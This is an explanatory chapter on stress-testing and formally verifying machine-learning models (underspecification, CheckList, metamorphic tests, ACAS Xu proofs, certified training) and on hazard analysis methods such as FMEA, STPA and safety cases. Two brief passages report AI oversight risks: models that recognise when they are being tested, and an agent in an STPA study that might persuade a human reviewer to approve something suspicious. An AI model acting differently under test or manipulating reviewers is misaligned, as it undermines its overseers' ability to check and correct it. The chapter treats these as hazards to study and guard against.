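Training for an invariance does not guarantee that the finished model has it, so a developer has to check. A *stress test* deliberately changes inputs or conditions to see whether a required property holds. A formal proof establishes the property for every input in a stated range. Both checks also matter for models that nobody trained to be invariant, because chance during ordinary training can affect how a model behaves in new conditions.

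### Equal test scores, different behaviour

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data. This is a problem when those models behave differently on other data.

Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Each infected person at first infects β others a day and stays infectious for *D* days on average, so early case numbers grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*. An early growth rate of 0.2 a day fits β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 and β = 0.7 with *D* = 2 equally well. But at the peak, 30% of the population would be infected at once in the first case and about 4.5% in the second. The developer's forecast depends on the value of *D* from which the fitting program happens to start.

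Neural networks have far more adjustable numbers, which start training at random values set by a *random seed*. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the seed. They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already learned from another image collection. They then tested all the copies on corrupted photographs and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, in percentage points.

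| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. On pixelated images, a copy two standard deviations above the mean would score about 25%, and a copy two standard deviations below it would score about 15%. Accuracy on ordinary images did not predict which copies would be more accurate on corrupted ones. Every copy lost most of its accuracy on pixelated images, so the seed explains the differences between copies but not the overall drop.

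The medical case study used a model designed for clinics, which detects eye damage caused by diabetes in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies that differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training, then tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' AUCs varied more on the 287 images from the new camera than on the 3,712 ordinary test images, and the smaller sample was unlikely to explain the difference (one-sided *p* = 0.007). Two copies' predicted probabilities were about equally reliable for the four familiar camera types but clearly differed in reliability for the new one.

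A clinic that bought a new camera could therefore get a better or worse model by luck. But the study included only one unfamiliar camera type, so it doesn't show how often this happens. A similar experiment on skin conditions gave weaker evidence. The accuracy of ten copies varied within several skin types, but the variation was hard to attribute to chance in only one of the four types examined (*p* = 0.03).

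The asthma fault in the pneumonia project had a different cause. It raised test scores, so any sufficiently accurate model would tend to learn it. In an underspecified problem, by contrast, some equally accurate models already behave well, so enforcing the right behaviour need not reduce accuracy. It did not reduce accuracy in the prostate study by Vallon and colleagues.

Later work applies the idea to comparisons between models. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) starts from an estimate by Christodoulou and colleagues that 86% of medical-image classification papers had a more than 5% chance of wrongly claiming that a new model was better. That estimate ignored differences between random seeds, and simulations that include them show that developers need stronger evidence to claim an improvement. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among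 Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalises the smallest stress test that can decide between two candidate models, which could spare developers many tests that both would pass.

### CheckList and tests without an answer key

D'Amour and colleagues also tested 100 versions of a model that scores how similar two sentences are. They compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking". The two scores should be equal, which a tester can check without knowing the correct score. In some versions, the gap between the scores closely followed the share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions that performed almost equally well on the ordinary test.

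*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned such checks into CheckList, a method and software tool with three kinds of test for language systems.

- A *minimum functionality test* uses simple inputs with known answers, such as "This is not a bad flight."
- An *invariance test* changes something irrelevant and requires the same prediction.
- A *directional expectation test* makes a change whose effect should go one way. For example, adding a complaint to a review must not make its predicted sentiment more positive.

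The tester writes a template and a list of words to insert, and the software generates the cases. In one invariance test, Ribeiro and colleagues replaced place names in tweets about airlines, changing Chicago to Dallas, for example. The predicted sentiment changed in 7.0% of cases for Microsoft's commercial system, 14.8% for Amazon's and 20.8% for Google's. Replacing people's names changed it in 2.4%, 9.1% and 15.1% of cases, respectively. These figures are for products sold in 2020, but the method applies to any system that accepts text.

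Ribeiro and colleagues also studied people who build language systems. Those who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many faults as those who did not. Prompting people to consider one ability at a time, such as handling negation or names, seems to help them think of failure modes.

Invariance and directional tests are forms of *metamorphic testing*, an older technique from software engineering. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes the *oracle problem* that this technique addresses: a tester often doesn't know the correct output, or finding it is impractical. The tester instead states a *metamorphic relation* that the outputs for related inputs must satisfy. For example, sin(*x*) = sin(π − *x*), so if a sine program gives different answers for 0.7 and π − 0.7, the tester can tell that it contains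 a fault without knowing the sine of 0.7.

### Obstacles that disappear in driving software

In *Metamorphic Testing of Driverless Cars*, Zhou and Sun (2019) tested obstacle detection in Apollo, Baidu's driving software. The software uses data from a lidar, a scanner that records its surroundings as a cloud of points by timing reflected laser light. Apollo discards points outside the area relevant to driving and looks for obstacles among the rest.

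Labelling every obstacle in thousands of scans would be expensive. Zhou and Sun instead added a few random points outside the relevant area, which should not make any obstacle inside it disappear. If *n*(*x*) is the number of obstacles the software finds in the original scan and *x*′ is the scan with the extra points, the relation is

*n*(*x*′) ≥ *n*(*x*)

If the software finds five obstacles in a scan but four after the tester adds ten points beyond the roadside, at least one count must be wrong. The tester can tell this without knowing how many obstacles are on the road.

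Zhou and Sun applied this test to 1,000 scans for each amount of noise. With 10 extra points, the software lost obstacles in 27 scans; with 100, in 121; and with 1,000, in 335. A single scan can contain more than 100,000 points, so even the largest addition was small.

The researchers reported the fault to Baidu, whose engineers accepted that it could occur and suggested further training on altered data, a method developers also use to teach models an invariance. The experiment does not show how often a car would have crashed, because it tested one component on single scans. A moving car scans the road many times a second and may detect an obstacle that it missed on the previous scan.

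Some relations need a tolerance. *DeepTest* (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2018) added artificial rain, fog and blur to road images and compared the steering angles that three networks predicted before and after. A small change in angle may be harmless, so the researchers had to decide how much to allow. A tighter limit produces more false alarms but misses fewer faults. They found thousands of cases in which the networks steered wrongly.

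### Metamorphic tests of language models

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) lists 191 relations from earlier research. Its software, LLMorph, implements 36 of them, and the researchers used these to run 561,297 groups of related inputs on three language models. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026), in *LLMORPH*, identify the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. These models are far behind the current best, so the results are better evidence about the method than about today's systems.

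False alarms were a major problem. Under one common relation, replacing a word with a synonym should not change a sentence's predicted sentiment. "Cheap" and "inexpensive" can be synonyms, but "a cheap thriller" is an insult and "an inexpensive thriller" is not. A model that correctly gives the two phrases different labels would therefore fail the test. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) investigates whether automatic checks on meaning can make such tests more reliable.

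A relation can also be too narrow. Models trained to ignore a cue placed before a question often still followed the cue when it came at the end of the prompt, so a test that placed cues only before the question would have missed the fault.

### Searching for the worst environment

A tester can also specify a family of shifts and look for the worst one. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021) developed a method for this in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*. The tester states which part of the data-generating process may change and by how much, and the method estimates the model's error under the worst of these changes from existing test data.

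Suppose a model predicts complications, and some hospitals order a blood test more readily than others. An invented test set contains four kinds of patients.

| Patients | Share of all patients | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mild illness, blood test | 60% | 4% |
| Mild illness, no blood test | 20% | 20% |
| Severe illness, blood test | 18% | 10% |
| Severe illness, no blood test | 2% | 50% |

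The average error is 9.2%. The developer wants to allow for other testing policies while keeping the mix of mild and severe illness fixed. They also assume that no policy makes tested or untested patients more than twice as common at a given severity. If *z* is the severity and *w* records whether the patient had the test, the task is to choose a new policy *q* that maximises

Σ<sub>*z*</sub> *P*(*z*) Σ<sub>*w*</sub> *q*(*w* | *z*) × error(*w*, *z*), with *q*(*w* | *z*) ≤ 2*P*(*w* | *z*)

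The worst policy doubles the proportion of untested patients, from 25% to 50% of mild cases and from 10% to 20% of severe ones. The error rises to 12% for mild cases and 18% for severe cases, or 13.2% overall. If the mix of patients could change as well, under the same limit of doubling, the worst error would be 14.4%. Some of that increase would come from sicker patients, which the developer may not be worried about.

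Real records contain too many variables for a table like this, so a second model has to estimate the error for each kind of patient. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria derive a correction that reduces the effect of mistakes in that second model and demonstrate the method on a real medical prediction task.

This test lets a developer see how the danger grows with the size of the shift, whereas the surgery estimator protects against shifts of any size. But the test works by giving more weight to cases already in the test data, so if every patient in the data had the blood test, it could not estimate the error for patients without it. It also assumes that the error rate for each kind of patient stays the same at the new hospital.

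### Stating a property of an aircraft network

All these tests examine a finite number of cases. For a small enough network, a program can sometimes prove that a property holds for infinitely many inputs. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original design looked up the best action in a table of more than two gigabytes, and that size was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Developers explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than three megabytes.

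Each network has about 13,000 parameters, with 300 hidden units in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (ρ), the angle to it (θ), its heading relative to the drone's (ψ) and the speeds of the two aircraft. The network scores five recommendations: "clear of conflict", which requires no turn, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The recommendation with the lowest score is selected.

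Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote down ten properties that the networks should have. One concerns another aircraft that is directly ahead and approaching:

- 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800 feet
- −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 radians, or about 3.4° to either side
- ψ ≥ 3.10 radians, which is nearly the opposite direction
- the drone's speed is at least 980 feet per second
- the other aircraft's speed is at least 960 feet per second

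For every input in this range, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

A solver searches the range for an input that breaks the rule. If it proves that none exists, the rule holds for every input in the range. If it finds one, it returns it as a *counterexample*, which anyone can check by running the network on it.

### How a solver reaches an answer

Each hidden unit in these networks is a *ReLU*, which passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. For any fixed choice of which units have positive inputs, the network reduces to linear equations, which standard methods can handle quickly. But 300 units allow 2<sup>300</sup> such choices, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, far too many to try one by one.

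A network with two units shows how solvers avoid most of this work. Let *x* lie between −1 and 1, and let

*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

To prove that *y* ≤ 1.5, the solver first bounds each term between 0 and 1. This only shows that *y* is at most 2, so the solver splits the range of *x* at 0. If *x* is positive, the second term is 0 and *y* = *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is negative, the first term is 0 and *y* = −*x*, which is also at most 1. This proves the property. If the required limit were 0.8 instead, the solver could return *x* = 0.9 as a counterexample.

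Reluplex, the solver of Katz and colleagues, postpones such splits. It starts with values that may violate some of the network's equations and repairs them step by step, splitting on a unit only after repairing it several times. The bounds it computes along the way often determine the states of other units. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the units was enough for the solver to determine the states of all the rest.

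They proved the head-on property for all 42 networks they tested, which took a total of 7.8 hours, or about 11 minutes per network. Another property requires the "clear of conflict" score to stay below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. They proved this for 41 of 45 networks in about 4.6 days, and the solver ran out of time on the other four.

The solver found counterexamples to a third property in 35 of 36 networks. The property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous recommendation and may continue to recommend a turn after an earlier one. The violations were real, but the property was too strict.

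### Faster and broader verification

Researchers now compare solvers in an annual competition. Eight teams entered the 2025 round, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reports results for 13 tools.

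Three of these tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu tasks within the limit of 116 seconds per task. One of them, PyRAT, proved the property about a distant, slow aircraft for all 45 networks in under three seconds each, not counting startup time. Some of this improvement comes from better hardware, since the leading tools use graphics processors, but solvers have also become much better at calculating bounds.

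The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108, and the organisers counted none of its answers as wrong. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

A model's parameter count doesn't reliably predict how hard the model is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 tasks on an image network with 138 million parameters, though some of those tasks allowed changes to only a few pixels. It solved only 123 of 200 tasks on two small transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, because their attention calculations are harder to bound.

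Some tasks resemble the shifts and invariances that developers want to specify. In one set, a generative network produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the solver must either prove that a classifier reads every version correctly or find a counterexample. Six tools solved all 72 tasks, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. The proofs cover only the slanted digits that the generative network can produce within the stated range, and these may differ from the ones people write.

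In another set, which concerns text, the developers turned sentences and their paraphrases into lists of numbers and drew a box around each group. The solver had to check whether a small classifier gives the required label to every point in the box. Two tools solved all 1,080 tasks and found counterexamples in 662 of them, even though training had been designed to prevent such errors. A counterexample may be a point that matches no real sentence, and a proof does not cover paraphrases outside the box.

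The competition also adopted a new format for writing properties. Unlike the old format, it can directly describe two runs of the same network, which an invariance such as *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*′) compares. One set of tasks in the new format tests whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, and four tools found counterexamples in all 50.

Solvers can be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. False proofs can be hard to detect. ACT, which made ten such errors elsewhere, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks and received full marks because no other tool had found a counterexample. The designers had removed most images with known counterexamples from that set, so the competition had little chance of exposing a false proof. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program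 can check.

### Training a network so that a proof is possible

*Certified training* prepares a network for such proofs. For each training image, the training procedure calculates bounds on every unit's output when each pixel may change by up to ε. It then trains the network so that even the worst output those bounds allow gives the correct label.

The simplest bounds can be too loose. In the two-unit example they allowed *y* to reach 2, although its true maximum is 1, and in a deep network such errors accumulate. Training on the bounds alone therefore makes a network unnecessarily cautious and less accurate. The method MTL-IBP minimises a mixture,

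(1 − *a*) × (error on the worst altered image that a search finds) + *a* × (error according to the bounds)

where the developer chooses *a*. A larger *a* makes proofs easier but usually lowers ordinary accuracy.

Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained this way. In the table, pixel values run from 0 to 1. "Proved accuracy" is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a solver has proved that no allowed change alters the label. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes of small images, and TinyImageNet has 200.

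| Network and allowed pixel change | Ordinary accuracy | Proved accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Networks with these guarantees are much less accurate than ordinary networks, which can exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Widening the network trained for the smaller pixel change improved its accuracy on unaltered images but reduced its proved accuracy. The wider network may still be at least as robust, because the solver left many more of its cases undecided.

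Some properties, such as the shape constraints in the prostate study, hold because of how the software builds the model, so guaranteeing them requires no solver. For controllers of physical systems, another approach is to find counterexamples, train on them and try the proof again. The 2026 competition includes a set of such networks, for which the property must hold throughout a bounded range of system states and not just close to individual examples. Three tools solved all 12 tasks, proving the property in six and finding counterexamples in the other six.

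### What a passed test or a proof covers

Before anyone used neural networks for ACAS Xu, certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. If a system passed that many independent random tests without a failure, a tester could be 95% confident that its failure rate was below about two in a million. That bound would hold only if each kind of encounter were as common in use as in the simulation. Any failures could also all lie in one small region that the simulation rarely reached.

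The proof of the head-on property has no such gaps within its range, but that range is tiny. Two aircraft approaching each other at a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second cover 1,800 feet in less than a second. The proof doesn't apply to the same encounter at 2,000 feet, where a turn might be more useful, and covering that case would require stating and proving another property. The proof also assumes the five inputs are correct, so it doesn't account for a faulty sensor.

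A proof also cannot show that the stated property is the right one. The guarantee for Tramèr and colleagues' digit classifier was valid, but it covered some wrong answers. Tests that rely on a fixed relation have the same weakness, although a person who reads the failures may notice that the relation is wrong, as with the two thrillers.

Current language models are much too large for these solvers, so their developers have to rely mainly on tests. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that recent models often recognise when they are being tested. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

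## Case reports and rules: listing hazards before deployment

A stress test or a proof can check only a property that someone has written down, so it matters a lot how engineers draw up the list. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) traces methods for doing this back to around the Second World War, when military operators recognised that many accidents came from avoidable design flaws. It discusses two methods that machine-learning developers could borrow. In failure mode and effects analysis, a team asks how each part or step could fail. In systems-theoretic process analysis, the team asks how the commands and decisions in a system could cause harm even if every part works. Most of the evidence on how well these methods suit machine learning comes from case reports, in which a team describes what it found in one system.

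### Failure mode and effects analysis

In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), a team lists the ways each step of a process could fail, with the cause and effect of each failure. It then rates how severe the effect would be, how often the failure is likely to occur and how hard it is to detect before it does harm, often on scales from 1 to 10. The team multiplies the three ratings to get the *risk priority number*, which it uses to decide which failures to address first.

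Suppose a hospital plans to use a model to screen chest X-rays for collapsed lungs and move suspicious images to the top of the radiologists' reading list. The FMEA might contain these entries.

| Failure | Effect | Cause | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a collapsed lung when the patient has no chest drain | Urgent treatment comes late | Most training images of collapsed lungs show a drain, which is part of the treatment | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 | Add images taken before treatment, and test on patients without drains |
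| Mistakes a fold of skin for a collapsed lung | A radiologist reads a healthy patient's image early | Few training images show skin folds | 3 | 6 | 5 | 90 | Add labelled images of skin folds |
| Scores an X-ray of the wrong body part | The score is meaningless | A technician mislabels the image | 4 | 2 | 2 | 16 | Reject images that are not chest X-rays |

The chest-drain entry is specific enough to test for, and it suggests that the model's output should be invariant to adding a drain to an image or painting one out.

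The drain and skin-fold failures both score 90, although the drain failure could kill a patient and the skin-fold failure wastes a few minutes. The ratings only rank failures, so a severity of 9 doesn't mean three times as much harm as a severity of 3. Suppose a late treatment does 1,000 times as much harm as an image read too early, an occurrence rating of 2 means one image in 10,000, and a rating of 6 means one in 100. The drain failure would then do ten times as much harm overall as the skin-fold failure. A team can reduce this problem by ranking failures first by severity, then by the product among failures of similar severity.

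*Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* presents a failure mode and effects analysis for an AI system in a clinical workflow. The highest score, 240, is for faulty predictions from a "non-robust model", rated 3 for occurrence, 8 for severity and 10 for detection. A hardware failure scores only 5, because it is rare and staff would almost certainly notice it. The ranking is plausible, but "non-robust model" is too general to guide training, because a developer would still have to work out which changes to the input cause faulty predictions.

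### An audit of a hip-fracture model

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) builds FMEA into a wider procedure for checking medical AI. The auditors establish what the system is for, map the steps of care around it and rank the risks. They then collect documents and data, test the model and decide what to change. Both developers and hospitals can carry out the audit. A developer can then retrain the model, while a hospital can only restrict its use, add human checks or withdraw it.

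Their main example is a model that detects hip fractures in X-rays. The University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022) reports that the model detected 95.5% of fractures, against 94.5% for the best radiologist. It also correctly cleared 99.5% of X-rays without a fracture, against 97% for the doctors. But the audit found that the model had missed an extremely obvious fracture and made a cluster of errors on patients with abnormal bones, such as those with Paget's disease. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, one of the researchers, said that only the audit had revealed these risks.

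Liu and colleagues use the missed fracture to illustrate *exploratory error analysis*, in which auditors look through a model's mistakes for common features and surprises. They also recommend testing subgroups of patients, which auditors choose partly from the FMEA. They advise confirming any pattern in a larger sample, because small subgroups can produce apparent failures by chance. Auditors therefore list some failure modes in advance and find others by examining a trained model's mistakes.

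The hip-fracture auditors rated severity and occurrence from 1 to 4. They left out detection because staff could not easily notice most of the failures, so nearly all would have had the same rating. A catastrophic failure that happens at most once in six months (4 × 1) gets the same score as a minor one that happens several times a day (1 × 4). Liu and colleagues warn that the product does not measure safety and that auditors should not set a threshold for an acceptable score. They also caution that FMEA lists can be incomplete and hard to reproduce.

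Another of their examples implies an invariance, that a diagnosis should not depend on which hospital supplied the scan. In a collection of brain scans, the largest differences were between hospitals rather than patients. If one hospital had supplied more ill people than healthy ones, a model could have learned to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. Standardising the images made scans from different hospitals more alike. An auditor can find this kind of problem in the data before anyone trains a model.

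### Systems-theoretic process analysis

*Systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) starts from the harm to be prevented and works back to its causes. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes its four steps, based on a handbook by Leveson and Thomas. For the chest X-ray model, the steps might go as follows.

1. *Define the losses and hazards.* A loss is an unacceptable outcome, such as a patient dying because treatment came too late. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss in the worst conditions, such as an urgent X-ray going unread for more than an hour. Reversing the hazard gives a constraint: no urgent X-ray may go unread for more than an hour.
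2. *Draw the control structure.* This diagram shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The model flags images, and the list software moves flagged images to the top. Radiologists read from the top down. A manager decides how many radiologists to call in, based on the average waiting time.
3. *Find the unsafe control actions.* For each command, the analyst asks whether it could cause a hazard by being absent, by being given when it shouldn't be, by coming at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or by lasting too long or not long enough. Moving an image to the top is unsafe, for example, if a more urgent image then has to wait.
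4. *Write the loss scenarios.* These explain how each unsafe action could come about, including through bad information or conflicting goals.

In one loss scenario, flagged images keep arriving on a busy night. One patient has a misplaced feeding tube, which is also urgent, but the model looks only for collapsed lungs, so the patient's image keeps dropping down the list. The manager sees that the average waiting time has fallen and doesn't call in another radiologist.

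In this scenario, the model, the software, the radiologists and the manager have all done what the design required. An FMEA of the model would probably miss the problem, because there is no component failure to enter in the first column. The hospital could fix it by having the software move any image to the top after 45 minutes.

An STPA of the pneumonia project might have helped in the same way. If the analyst had drawn intensive care as a control action, they would have had to ask what happens to asthmatic patients who don't receive it. This is easier to see in hindsight, and an analyst who thought of the hospital's admission policy as background might have left it off the diagram.

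*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* notes that STPA, unlike FMEA, does not focus on how likely each risk is. This suits new systems, which may have no data on failure rates, but a long unranked list of risks is hard to act on. Mylius suggests concentrating on the losses that matter most to the people concerned. The analyst can trace each unsafe action to a loss and set aside the actions that lead only to minor losses.

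### Applying STPA to AI agents

Mylius tested STPA on a planned set of safeguards around an AI agent that helps a company's researchers and might leak confidential code. Other researchers had outlined an argument that these safeguards would be adequate. Mylius found possible causes of failure that were not explicit in the outline. For example, staff might delay shutting the agent down because its work was commercially urgent. A command to clear the agent's memory might fail, with nothing in place to check whether it had worked. The agent might persuade a human reviewer to approve something suspicious.

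This shows that STPA can find organisational causes as well as technical ones, but not that it finds more than other methods. The outline was never meant to be complete, and Mylius accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes. The demonstration covered only one of 18 hazards and followed four unsafe actions in detail, and the safeguards had been described but not implemented. Mylius recommends a trial on a real system, with information from its developers.

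STPA may take less effort than its reputation suggests. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, identified defects in a service. Fixing these in advance would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. However, the pilot concerned the service's reliability, and useful warnings are easier to recognise after the incidents have happened.

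*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that help people write hazard analyses. The hazards it identifies include an unlogged call to the language model, a report sent out with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. The researchers derived 29 principles from such hazards and tied each one to a place in their software that enforces it. Most of these principles could not be taught to a model. Only the tampered description resembles the misleading cues that consistency training addresses, and the tool must still take the rest of that description into account.

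There is little evidence on how developers respond to these methods in practice. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* reports interviews with 30 people in industry about how they manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning, including their first reactions to FMEA and STPA. The researchers concluded that both methods could add useful structure but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry. First reactions can't show whether the methods prevent harm. A more informative study would have separate teams analyse the same system with different methods and compare what each team missed.

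### A safety case for a braking system

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, a system that brakes when a car is about to hit a pedestrian. SMIRK runs in a simulator, and its developers stress that nobody should use it in a real car. When radar detects an object that the car will reach within four seconds, a neural network decides whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. A second network rejects images that are too different from the training data.

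A workshop identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which is very likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake hard when there is no pedestrian, which can be fatal too, and the driver can do almost nothing to prevent it. Making the network more likely to report pedestrians reduces the first hazard but increases the second. Borg and colleagues learned that the score used to choose between trained networks involves this trade-off, so the whole team has to agree on it.

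A system's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work. SMIRK's covers only a single-lane rural road on a clear day, with the sun overhead, no other traffic, a top speed of 70 km/h, and at most one pedestrian, who moves at less than 15 km/h. Even so, the safety case needed 34 kinds of document and evidence.

A narrow domain keeps the list of hazards manageable, but the excluded hazards still exist. SMIRK's requirements don't cover people sitting or lying on the road, and its training data contain no heavy snow. If a company sold such a system, someone would have to make sure that drivers did not rely on it in those situations.

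Inside the domain, the requirements allow the network to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. They also require that, in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the network miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one image. If misses were independent, a network that missed 7% of the time would break the sequence rule in about 4.2% of sequences, more than four times the permitted 1%, and would have to reduce its miss rate to about 3.3% to comply. But consecutive images look alike, so misses probably come in runs, which makes the separate sequence rule more useful.

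Reviewers from the partner organisations formally inspected the first draft of the requirements and added two that were missing, one that the network should recognise pedestrians regardless of their size and another that it should do so regardless of their appearance. Without the inspection, a team might have trained and tested the network without either requirement.

Borg and colleagues also found a weakness that they could not fix within the simulator. For objects that should not trigger braking, they used spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders. A real car would encounter animals, rubbish bags and much else, so a low rate of false alarms on simple shapes is weak evidence of how often it would brake unnecessarily.

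### From a hazard to a training constraint

The requirement on appearance shows how an entry in a hazard list can become a training constraint. The table takes the hazard, the requirement and the idea for the test from Borg and colleagues. The invariance and the penalty are one way to fill in the steps between them.

| Step | Entry | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The car does not brake for a pedestrian | Which harms to include, and how serious they are |
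| Requirement | The network identifies pedestrians irrespective of appearance | What "appearance" covers, and how many misses to accept |
| Invariance | *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*′), where *x* and *x*′ show the same scene with different pedestrians, and *f* is the network's probability that a pedestrian is present | Whether the difference between the images is really irrelevant |
| Training constraint | Add the penalty λ(*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′))² to the training objective | How large to make λ |
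| Test | Compare detection rates on pedestrians who were not in the training data | How large a difference to allow |

A simulator makes the paired inputs easy to produce. Borg and colleagues sent each of eight simulated people through the same 616 scenarios, which varied the person's speed, direction and distance from the car. An image of a man in casual clothes therefore has a counterpart showing a woman in business clothes at the same point on the same road.

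The invariance applies only to whether the network detects a pedestrian. The network also draws a box around the person, and that output needs to be equivariant instead, because the box has to be smaller for a child than for an adult.

Only three of the eight people appeared in the network's training data, and all three were adults. The data for the final check contained a child, a construction worker and a woman in business clothes. This is a demanding test of invariance to appearance, because the network had never trained on a child. But by leaving children out of the training data, the developers gave up the most direct way of teaching the network to recognise them. The test also can't cover everyone, since all the simulated children are boys and all the road workers are men.

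Some of the judgements in the table are less deliberate than they look. Borg and colleagues took their accuracy target of 93% from an example in the guidance they were following, then checked that it suited SMIRK. A mistake in the invariance may be the most dangerous, because a test based on that invariance contains the same mistake and won't catch it.

### Hazards that no invariance covers

To avoid braking for no reason, the network has to change its answer when a traffic cone replaces the pedestrian in an image, which is the opposite of an invariance. Training it only to ignore differences in appearance could make it worse at this, just as some image classifiers became less responsive to meaningful changes. The developer therefore also needs pairs of images with different correct answers.

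Other requirements concern speed and accuracy. SMIRK has to process at least ten images a second and locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres. A network could treat all pedestrians alike and still be too slow or too inaccurate. If an image comes from outside the operational design domain, the network should usually reject it rather than give the same confident answer it would give for an image inside the domain.

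Training also can't remove hazards that lie outside the model. The patient with the misplaced feeding tube needs a different rule in the list software, and the company whose staff might hesitate to shut down an AI agent has to give someone the authority to do it. Both hazards were found by looking at the system around the model, and a list of only invariances would not have included them.

### Aviation: one law and several drafts

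The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its requirements for high-risk systems reach aviation through separate aviation rules, which are still in preparation. On 10 November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a new set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a public consultation of three months. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that a second proposal will connect the general specifications to existing aviation regulations.

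Under the proposal, organisations would have to define each system's operational domain, show that the training, validation and test data represent it, and monitor the system in service. A safety-related system could not keep learning during operation, so a developer would have to retrain it offline and document the change.

In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests questions to ask anyone seeking approval for an AI system. They include what the system should not be used for, whether the evidence covers abnormal and extreme conditions, and how the developer has verified that the model is robust. A developer would struggle to answer these well without some list of failure modes. But the questions are about evidence for the finished model and don't require a particular training method.

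EASA also publishes concept papers as guidance for applicants. In June 2026 it released a proposed third issue and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). This issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with no human present. EASA wrote that the previous issue, from 2024, "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance", although EASA may refer to it in individual certification projects.

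*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA sets high-level objectives but gives developers little help in turning assumptions about a whole aircraft system into a stated domain for one neural network. This step matters most for writing invariances, yet it is where the guidance is least detailed. For example, if an aircraft may land in rain, someone has to decide how rain could change the camera image.

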